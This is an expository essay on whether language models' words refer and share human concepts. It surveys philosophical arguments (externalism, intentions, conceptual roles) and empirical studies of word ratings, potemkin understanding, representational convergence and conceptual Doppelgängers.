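A person who asks a chatbot about penguins normally takes the word "penguin" in the answer to be about penguins. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) is, given the preceding text. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error in these predictions over an enormous quantity of text. Developers then usually train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Because the model learned the word "penguin" from text, without any contact with penguins, philosophers disagree about whether its word has the same content as ours.

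### What a system is for

Externalism explains how Putnam can talk about elms without being able to recognise one. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, note that Patrick Butlin applied externalism to AI in 2021 and concluded that chatbots' words can carry human concepts but those of pure language models cannot.

Butlin's reason is that what a system represents depends on what it is for. A medical chatbot has to diagnose patients. It would most likely do this by building a record of their symptoms, such as a red patch of skin on the calf, so parts of the system have the function of carrying information about skin. The only function of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was to continue text, and information about words was enough for that. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in one trivia test, but Butlin argues that it could do this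 by registering that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, without representing anything about the two kings. People also used GPT-3 for tasks that weren't about text, but Butlin counts only the purposes that shaped how a system was built.

A chatbot with the right function must also be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent that some skin is red and that a plant is green, it must be able to represent green skin and a red plant. Butlin then argues that a chatbot's lack of senses doesn't prevent it from borrowing concepts, because each of the usual explanations of how people borrow them would cover chatbots too. If a chatbot calls a pen mark a "tattoo" and a user corrects it, a well-designed one will defer by changing how it uses the word. It will treat its own use of "shingles" and a patient's as obviously about the same disease, as the Schroeters' joint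 practices require. And if one of its symbols becomes active whenever users report headaches, that symbol covaries with headaches, much as Fodor thought a person could use experts as instruments.

Many current systems fall between Butlin's two categories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine a language model with a harness, a program that passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, returns the results to the model, and may adapt the system's behaviour based on the outcomes of its actions. Some of these systems also take images as input.

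By Butlin's criterion, this kind of training matters more than the images. If developers reward a system for booking the right flight, its success or failure helps to shape it, and its inner states can acquire functions that concern flights. Connecting a model that has only learned to continue text to a browser doesn't give the model such functions, though the assembled system might have them because its designers built it for that purpose. Training ordinary chatbots on ratings is harder to classify. The chatbot's function concerns the world if raters reward true answers, but it may concern only what people like to read if they reward whatever seems true to them.

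### Borrowing a reference

Mandelkern and Linzen look at where a model's words come from instead of what the model is for. In an example adapted from Putnam, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence. Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, while the ants haven't said anything.

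Luke's only information about Peano is one false sentence he read. If his beliefs fixed what his word refers to, it would refer to Gödel, the only person they fit. Luke differs from the ants because he got the word from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the sentence Luke read gets the word from the same community. Critics object that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that symbols alone don't determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history of use, and that this history can fix their reference even if the model has no access to it.

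Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and transmits his replies. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would presumably say that he can refer to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy wants to get out, and a language model may not want anything. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a linguistic community in the way that Luke does.

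In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), the philosopher Steffen Koch argues that a model's words refer even if the model has no mental states. He starts from Kripke's theory of names, in which someone gives a thing its name and later speakers pick the name up from one another, each intending to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has no such intention, so his use refers to the aardvark.

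In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, a later reply to a critic, Koch argues that a speaker's intention to use a name as others have used it matters only because it keeps the new use continuous with the old one. People need this intention because they are free to break off a practice. A language model's design secures the same continuity, because developers build the model to use words as they are used in its training texts. Koch extends the argument from names to words for kinds of thing.

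Mitchell Green objects in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) that a model uses words very differently from us. For instance, a model trained on text can't look at a beach ball and call it red, as a person can. Koch answers that borrowing a word's reference has never required being able to recognise what it refers to. That seems right, as Luke and Putnam both show.

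Another difficulty, which seems more serious, is that a chatbot can continue two practices of using the same name. If a user tells it that her aardvark is called Napoleon, it will then use the name for the aardvark in some sentences and for the emperor in others. Something has to determine which practice each sentence belongs to.

### The argument from intentions

For human speakers, the obvious answer is that their intentions determine this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, build their case on that answer:

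1. What an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the intentions and related attitudes of whoever produces it.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

In their main example for the first premise, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally assume that she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita's statement is false. If that judgment is correct, her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", although her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

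They then extend the point to all words, even unambiguous ones. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own and could belong to any number of languages, so a speaker has to intend to follow one set of conventions. For example, someone who says "There is something in the boot" could be talking about a car in British English or footwear in Canadian English. The intention doesn't have to be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and her intention consists in the fact that a thought containing the animal concept explains what she said.

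Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for the second premise.

- Software divides text into tokens for efficiency, so many tokens are not meaningful units, and "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the writer meant.
- The same type of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it registers that its data are language.
- Training rewards only the prediction of tokens. If a model has any intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens.
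- When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there. A model has only information about which tokens tend to follow which.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree with externalists less than their conclusion suggests. They agree that Luke doesn't have to know anything true about Peano to refer to him. But they follow Kripke in holding that Luke must intend to use the name as his source did, and they think a model can't intend this.

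An externalist can deny that the intention is essential, as Koch does. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, go further and argue that existing theories of reference are too centred on human beings. They propose that a system can refer to the main source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has only one vector for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. If a famous boxer is the main source of the information linked to that name, the model would refer to him even when telling another Muhammad his credit score.

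One could also accept that borrowing requires an intention and argue that models might have one. Mandelkern and Linzen think the most plausible requirement is an implicit intention to use words as the community does. A child who has never thought about reference can have such an intention, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

The objection about "bat" and "Muhammad" seems weaker given that the single vector is only the starting point. Rhee (2026) points out in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that a transformer (the usual design for language models) repeatedly updates each token's representation according to the surrounding text. So "Paris" has a different representation in a sentence about the Louvre than in one about Paris, Texas. The state that leads a model to produce "bat" in an answer about mammals can also differ from the state that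 leads it to produce "bat" in an answer about cricket. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definition, an implicit intention depends on which inner state explains the words. To defend their second premise, they would have to show that these states are not concepts, and the shared starting vector doesn't show that.

Their description of the mechanism also isn't enough to support their conclusion. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea observes that a similar description of neurons firing wouldn't mention attitudes either, though people have them. The point about training is stronger, since it resembles Butlin's. It gives a reason to think that even two well-separated states for "bat" are about kinds of text.

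Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald take a position between full reference and none. They suggest that a model's outputs derive their meaning from human texts, somewhat as a photocopy derives its meaning from the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a thought experiment. Suppose the people who wrote the training texts had spoken a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. The model would have ended up with the same weights and outputs, so it isn't sensitive to what the texts mean. But Izzy, who also knows only text, would have learned the same habits from such a language. If the thought experiment shows that the model's words have no meaning, it seems to show the same about his. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes another intermediate position. It denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication but allows the model's outputs a derivative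 meaning, based on design intention.

### Roles and profiles

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill think this debate gives reference too much importance. They are answering Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use the word "coconut" correctly. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the word means.

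Piantadosi and Hill ask what makes something a postage stamp. A country could make stamps out of glass, or make them larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. A model that has learned how stamps are connected with paying, letters and delivery therefore has an important part of the concept. Text can supply these connections because human concepts shaped it, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity because gravity produces them.

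Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of connections doesn't determine what it is a pattern of. Even "and", which seems the best case for a conceptual role theory, has a structure that an electrical circuit can share. The circuit's output is on exactly when both inputs are on, but the circuit doesn't mean *and*. The example of four towns in a rectangle raised the same difficulty for measuring content by distances. Piantadosi and Hill can partly answer it, because they allow that reference is one aspect of a word's role, important for some concepts but not others. Reference presumably is important for "coconut", so a model trained on text would still lack part of that concept.

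*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) raises a more general doubt about learning meanings from use. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57 and now works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. Her earlier sums also fit another operation, which Kripke called "quus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Those sums don't show that she meant *plus*, and the paper argues that a model based only on finite past uses therefore can't capture what a word means. But Kripke's argument was about people, whose past uses are just as finite. To separate models from people, a critic would need an answer to Kripke that works only for people.

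Rhee, a physicist, thinks that both sides treat reference too much like a single link between a word and a thing. He proposes instead a "referential profile", an organised set of ways to identify a thing, distinguish it from others, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. Someone with a profile for "Paris" can correct a person who calls it the capital of Germany, and can tell the French city from Paris in Texas. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, whereas a model can build one only from the traces that perception and memory leave in text. Rhee therefore concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference.

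This helps explain how one word can continue two practices without confusing them. It also fits the evidence that people can talk to each other even when they associate very different things with a word. But Putnam's two Oscars could have the same profile for "water" while referring to different liquids, so a profile doesn't determine what the word refers to. Rhee accepts this part of externalism and presents his account as an extension of it.

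### One system and the word "red"

The five accounts of what two believers share lead to different conclusions about one case. Ana believes that ripe tomatoes are red. A chatbot trained only on text and people's ratings produces the sentence "Ripe tomatoes are red."

On the simplest account, Ana and the chatbot share content if both are related to the proposition that ripe tomatoes are red. Theories of propositions don't settle whether the chatbot is related to it. Stalnaker would ask whether the chatbot has states that indicate how things are and guide what it does. Hanks and Soames would ask whether any of its computations is an act of predicating redness of tomatoes.

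Many externalists would say that the chatbot's word has the same content as Ana's. Koch and Butlin could agree if the ratings gave the chatbot a function that concerns the world, but Butlin would disagree if the chatbot only continues text. Some philosophers also believe in phenomenal concepts, which only people who have had a certain experience can possess. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has always lived in a black-and-white room. If there is a phenomenal concept of red, neither Mary nor the chatbot has it. Butlin replies that Mary must have some concept she expresses with "red", and that this concept would be enough for her to understand "Rashes are typically red".

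On a conceptual role theory, the chatbot has part of the concept. On Sellars's theory, for example, it has only the inferential part of the function of "red". It can infer "red" from "scarlet", but it doesn't say "red" in response to red things or stop at red lights. A person born blind can at least act on what others say about red things. A strict holist would deny that either the chatbot or Ben shares Ana's concept.

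If Stich is right that belief reports compare someone's state with the reporter's own, whether Ana can truly say that a chatbot believes or knows something about red depends on why she is asking. If she is choosing paint and the chatbot recommends red for a warm effect, she can truly say that it thinks red is a warm colour. But if she needs someone to take the red tomatoes off a conveyor belt, it would be false to say that the chatbot knows which ones are red.

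On a relational account, Ana and the chatbot share a thought only if their thoughts are linked. In conversation, Ana takes for granted that the chatbot's "red" is about the colour she calls "red". The chatbot's replies usually fit this assumption, which may be enough for a link on Prosser's or the Schroeters' account. For Onofri, a link requires knowledge on both sides, so there is no link if the chatbot can't know anything.

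Suppose developers train the system further with a camera and a robot arm, and reward it for picking ripe tomatoes. Butlin would have much less reason to deny that the system represents redness. The word "red" would play a role in the system closer to the one it plays for Ana, and it would be true to say that the system knows which tomatoes are red. But anyone who thinks that a phenomenal concept of red requires conscious experience would still want to know whether the system has such experience.

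### Meaning for readers, reference and belief

Some of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether an output means something to its readers, whether the system refers to anything, and whether it believes what readers take its words to mean.

Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers can learn from a model's output. They say that readers give it an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. When someone asks whether any mammals can fly and gets the answer "Yes, a bat is a mammal", she takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that makes the answer relevant. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, nobody has told her anything, so she isn't relying on testimony. She may be relying on the model the way people rely on a thermometer.

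Koch makes a stronger claim about the words. He distinguishes what a word refers to from what its producer means to refer to, and argues only that a model's words refer. So "Peano" in an output could refer to Peano even if the model doesn't mean to refer to anyone. The claim that the system itself refers goes further, and on most views referring requires intentions.

Even if a model's words carry human concepts, the model may not believe what it writes. Software usually chooses each token partly at random, so a model may write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" one time and credit Gödel the next. On Koch's account, both sentences are about real mathematicians, and the first is false. It doesn't follow that the model ever believed the first, which would require a fairly stable inner state that interacts with its other states as beliefs do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues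 that training on prediction doesn't rule out such states, and that the argument against them may apply to too many other systems. It also points out that models trained on natural language have developed coding abilities that nobody trained them for.

Ana and a chatbot can believe the same thing only if the chatbot has beliefs. If its words refer to things but it has no beliefs, its sentences can contradict what Ana believes, but she and the chatbot don't disagree. A system that acts provides more evidence about whether it has beliefs than one that only answers questions. Suppose it tells Ana that Peano proved the theorem, and she then asks it to find the original proof. If it searches Peano's papers, we have some reason to say it believed what it told her. If it goes straight to Gödel's papers, its answer probably didn't express a belief.

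## What tests and internal measurements show about AI concepts

When Ana asks the system to find the original proof, she is informally testing the concepts behind its words. Researchers test them more systematically, by giving models tasks that psychologists devised for comparing people and by measuring patterns of activation inside the networks. The age of the models matters, because a model from 2022 may fail at something later models do well.

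### Rating words and sorting objects

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four language models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared the results with people's ratings. Seven scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is, don't refer directly to the senses or the body. Six measure how much one experiences the thing through a particular sense, and five measure how much one experiences it through actions with a particular part of the body. For example, *flower* gets one rating for smell and another for actions of the torso.

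People's ratings also differ from one another, so Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than the people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Scales | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

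Only GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on images as well as text, had any successes on the senses and movement. Google's Gemini was also trained on both, while GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely associated with vision. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

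Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help, though they couldn't isolate the effect because the companies publish few details about training. Something else seems to have contributed, because GPT-4 also matched people better than GPT-3.5 did on taste, and people's ratings for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for sight. GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people about taste was 2.79 standard deviations below the usual agreement between people, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below.

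All four models date from 2022 or 2023. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 newer, openly available models on abstract words, using two experiments in which people list the properties a word brings to mind. No model's lists correlated with people's above 0.37, although the human data would have allowed a correlation above 0.9. The models came closer to people when asked to rate words instead of listing properties. So a model may answer sensibly when asked how much emotion goes with *justice*, but not mention emotion when asked only to describe justice.

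These tests mostly measure conceptions. For one scale, Xu and colleagues asked how arousing "human beings think each word is", which a model could answer correctly without being aroused by anything. A florist with no sense of smell would give roses an unusual rating for smell, but most people would say she has the concept of a rose.

Psychologists can avoid choosing scales in advance by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Given an apple, a pear and a hammer, most people would choose the hammer. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), one dataset contains 4.7 million of these judgements by 12,340 people about images of 1,854 objects.

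In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected the same number of judgements from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are about as old as the models Xu and colleagues used. They used each model's choices to place every object on 66 dimensions, giving similar values to objects the model tended to treat as alike. The objects formed clusters like those in people's judgements, and the researchers could interpret the dimensions. The arrangement also matched patterns of activity in several regions of the human brain, including some that respond strongly to faces or places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with people's but are not identical to them. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025)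 argues that a model can acquire such representations just by learning to predict text.

The task shows the overall arrangement of many objects well, but it can miss finer differences. Two people who disagree about whether penguins are more like chickens or whales would still both choose the hammer as the odd one out among a penguin, a chicken and a hammer. The task may also become less informative with newer models. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses it to try to bring models closer to people. If developers train a model to match people's choices, its later agreement with them is weaker evidence that it would have formed similar concepts without that training.

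### Defining a haiku and writing one

A teacher can find out whether a pupil understands haikus by asking for just a definition and a few examples, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A pupil who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly and make the same mistake in his poems.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, define this formally. An interpretation f of a concept is a rule that marks each possible example or definition as right or wrong. Let f* be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people actually have. A minimal set of questions S is a keystone if no interpretation in H except f* agrees with f* on all of S. A good exam for people is a keystone. But a model's interpretation may lie outside H, in which case it could agree with f* on every exam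 question and differ from it elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and were then tested on using the ones they had defined correctly. When asked whether something was an example of the concept, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The published rate is 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.) They also failed about 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at producing examples, with 23% failures, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%.

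In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no human interpretation of the concept would produce this combination of answers, and that the models' representations of concepts are incoherent rather than just mistaken.

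Some of these failures resemble human ones. People can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a stranger's account of a quarrel, and students sometimes memorise definitions they can't apply. The argument assumes that people rarely do this, so the models' failure rates would be more informative alongside those of people who had given correct definitions. The kind of task a model fails also matters. Someone who sings out of tune and winces at the result has the concept of being in tune, and GPT-4o's verdict on its own rhyme is similarly some evidence that it has the concept of rhyme. Errors in recognising examples are harder to explain this way. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current systems fail.

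More recent evidence comes from Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026, where AI agents write the posts. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared 73,899 posts and comments on Moltbook with 189,838 on Reddit, in five pairs of forums with matching topics. Agents and people organised the same topic around partly different sets of related terms. The difference was largest in forums for confessing troubles, but the agents closely matched the human pattern in forums about consciousness.

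A few agents may be responsible for much of this difference, since the most active 1% of authors wrote 47.7% of the text on Moltbook, compared with 13.5% on Reddit. The agents' owners had also told them what to be interested in and how to write, and Goyal and colleagues couldn't tell which agents were acting on their own.

### Neighbours inside two networks

Comparing neighbours is also one of the main ways to find out whether two networks resemble each other internally. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their most striking evidence came from comparing vision models given pictures with language models given the matching captions. The more capable the language models were, the more their arrangements of the captions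 resembled the vision models' arrangements of the pictures.

One of their measures is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. Suppose there are n items, and each network represents every item as a point. For each item i, list the k items closest to it in the first network, N₁(i), and the k closest in the second, N₂(i). The overlap is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

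overlap = (1/n) × Σ |N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k.

Networks A and B, which placed *cat*, *dog*, *hammer* and *saw* at different distances, have an overlap of 1 when k = 1, because in both networks *cat* and *dog* are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are *hammer* and *saw*. If *dog* and *hammer* swap places in B, no item keeps its nearest neighbour and the overlap is 0.

Two unrelated networks would still share some neighbours by chance. Each item has n − 1 possible neighbours, so if each network lists the k nearest, the expected fraction shared is k/(n − 1). The usual test has 1,024 picture-caption pairs and k = 10, which gives 10/1,023, or slightly less than 1%.

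Other measures compare all the distances or similarities among the items at once, and chance affects these much more. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that such scores rise with a network's width, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent an item. Any number in the first network will correlate slightly by chance with any number in the second. With 1,024 items, the squared correlation averages only about 0.001, but two networks that are each 1,000 numbers wide have a million such pairs, whose chance correlations add up.

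Network width can inflate centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. If two networks of width d contained only independent random noise, their CKA over n items would be about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.16 for a width of 192 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192, roughly the range of widths in the usual test. The numbers inside real networks are less varied than noise, so the inflation is smaller, but it still raises the scores of wide networks more.

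Depth has a similar effect. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of the other, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 accidental scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. More capable networks tend to be wider and deeper, so they could seem to converge even if they had nothing in common.

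Gröger and colleagues correct for this by randomly assigning the captions to the wrong pictures, using the same assignment for every layer, and again recording the best match between layers. They repeat this many times and find the threshold t that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score s then becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if s is below t. For example, if the raw score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20.

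Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after correction. So as the language models become more capable, their representations increasingly match those of the vision models in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. The language models in the test date from 2023 or earlier, so it is not yet known whether the trend continues in the much more capable systems of 2026.

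### Structure without distances

The measures that survived the correction differ from the others in two ways. They use only an item's immediate surroundings, and they ignore distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) investigates which difference matters.

You et al. used the minimum spanning tree as a measure that covers all the items but ignores distances. Such a tree is like the road network that connects 1,024 towns with the shortest possible total length of road, which takes 1,023 roads. They built a tree for each network and counted the fraction of connections that two trees shared. On the same kind of test, all 204 pairings shared more connections than chance would explain, and pairings with more neighbour overlap also tended to have more similar trees (rank correlation 0.968).

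They then required the networks to match on distances too. A shared connection counted in full only if its relative length was the same in both networks, and counted less the more the lengths differed. On a tolerant setting, where a 10% difference in length cut a connection's weight to 0.91, the networks kept 85.6% of their neighbour overlap and 83.0% of their shared tree. On a stricter setting, where the same difference cut the weight to 0.39, they kept 39.2% and 34.9%. The advantage of larger models also faded, which is more telling because any stricter rule would lower the scores. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge much more on relations among items, both nearby and overall, than on distances.

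The part of this conclusion about distances seems well supported, but the tree may capture less global structure than it appears to. A minimum spanning tree always connects each item to its nearest neighbour. With 1,024 items, these connections make up at least 512 of the tree's 1,023, so two networks that matched only on nearest neighbours would share at least half of their trees' connections. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

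Neither paper shows that two networks have the same concepts. Shuffling tests only whether the networks have anything in common. Suppose the 1,024 items fall into 16 equal categories, such as birds, bridges and portraits, and two networks match only in how they sort items into these categories. In each network, an item's 10 nearest neighbours are a random selection from its category. The expected overlap is 10/63, or about 16%, which is 16 times the chance level, even though the networks share no concept finer than *bird*. Townsend's face-recognition networks had high overall scores for a similar reason.

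As with Laakso and Cottrell's colour samples, the experimenters also decide in advance which points in the two networks correspond, here by pairing pictures with captions. The match alone therefore doesn't determine what the points are about. The results still make it more plausible that different systems form similar categories, as the theory of natural latents suggests, though nobody in these studies checked whether the theorem's conditions hold.

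### A second concept for the same thing

Suppose researchers find a state in a model that becomes active whenever people would talk about coffee cups, and the state is inactive while the model makes a certain plan. The plan may still involve coffee cups, because the model may represent them in another way. In *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls a separate concept that serves some of the same purposes as the first its conceptual Doppelgänger. For example, the model might plan a path for an object of a certain shape and density without ever connecting that object with coffee.

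The astronomer's concepts of Hesperus and Phosphorus are Doppelgängers until she learns that they are one planet. Benson-Tilsen also imagines a man with a brain injury who says he can't see the cup in front of him, but whose hand goes straight to the handle. The man also knows that cups usually hold less than a pint. One understanding of cups guides his speech, and another guides his hand. Similarly, an official may use one idea of a policy at press conferences and a different one when making decisions.

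A Doppelgänger that completely copied a concept would be fairly easy to find, because its activity would closely follow the original's. But a Doppelgänger may cover only part of what the original does, be spread across many other skills, or exist only when the mind needs it. Benson-Tilsen adds that punishing a mind for thinking about something would tend to produce Doppelgängers, since the mind would look for other ways to understand the same part of the world. One internal state may also be involved in thinking about several things, so finding it active doesn't show which of them the mind is thinking about.

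Benson-Tilsen argues that this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The argument also doesn't show that models lack human concepts, since people have Doppelgängers too. But it may explain potemkin understanding, because one set of states could produce the definition of a haiku and a largely separate set could produce the poem. *The Grounding Gap* may provide another example. The study used sparse autoencoders and found features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to sensation, inner feelings and social life, although the properties that models list for abstract words hardly resemble those that people list.

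Finding a concept in a system doesn't show what the system does with it. A state for Paris and a state for rain might both be active because a model believes that it is raining in Paris, because it is considering whether it is, or because a user has asked it to write a story. In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed propositional interpretability, which aims to interpret a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. He describes an ambitious goal called thought logging, in which a program would continuously record all the relevant attitudes in an AI system.

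Such a log would be the most direct way to find out whether Ana and a system believe the same thing, but defenders of the competing accounts of the chatbot's "red" would also disagree about what to write in the log. An externalist, for instance, couldn't fill it in from activations alone.

### Shared content or shared labels

A system may have used the word "haiku" as people do in every conversation so far without sharing their concept of a haiku. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates half the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time, and gets 76% right because it ignores air resistance. The first program understands falling better if understanding means performing well, but the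 second does if understanding means having the right internal model. In that case, test scores are only indirect evidence of understanding.

New cases help to separate the two programs. If the table has entries for one second and two seconds but none between them, it gives no answer for one and a half, while the formula gives about 11 metres. Cases that are new to a language model are hard to find because it has been trained on so much text. For poetry, Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their examples from competitions held after each model's training data ended. A model that recognises haikus among such poems, and in a language or layout where it has rarely seen them, has more than a list of famous examples.

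Correction is a second source of evidence. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for a poster that is more appealing to a five-year-old. She wants bold shapes and less text, but the system adds bright colours and cartoons. If she replies that the poster is too childish, the system may remove the cartoons and leave all the text. The paper proposes that the system show which features it has inferred from the request, so that she can correct its interpretation instead of the poster.

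A good test would check whether the correction also changes how the system handles related tasks. If the system has revised its understanding of what appeals to young children, it should also design a simpler book cover the next day, assuming it keeps a record of the conversation. A good test would also include false corrections. Burge's patient deferred to a doctor about arthritis, but he presumably wouldn't have believed a passer-by who told him something obviously false about it. If a system accepts whatever a user tells it, including that a haiku has nine lines, its acceptance of true corrections is poor evidence that it defers to people who know the subject.

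These two tests only observe what a system produces, and Subramonyam and colleagues note that the interpretation a system displays may not match its internal state. Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing the state and seeing what else changes. If they found a feature that is active when a model defines a haiku, they could suppress it and then ask the model to define the form, recognise examples, write one and correct a faulty one. If all four abilities decline, while the model can still write limericks and count syllables, the feature probably carries something close to a single concept with much the same role as ours. If only the definition gets worse, the feature supports what the model says about haikus, and the model uses some other state, perhaps a Doppelgänger, to write them.
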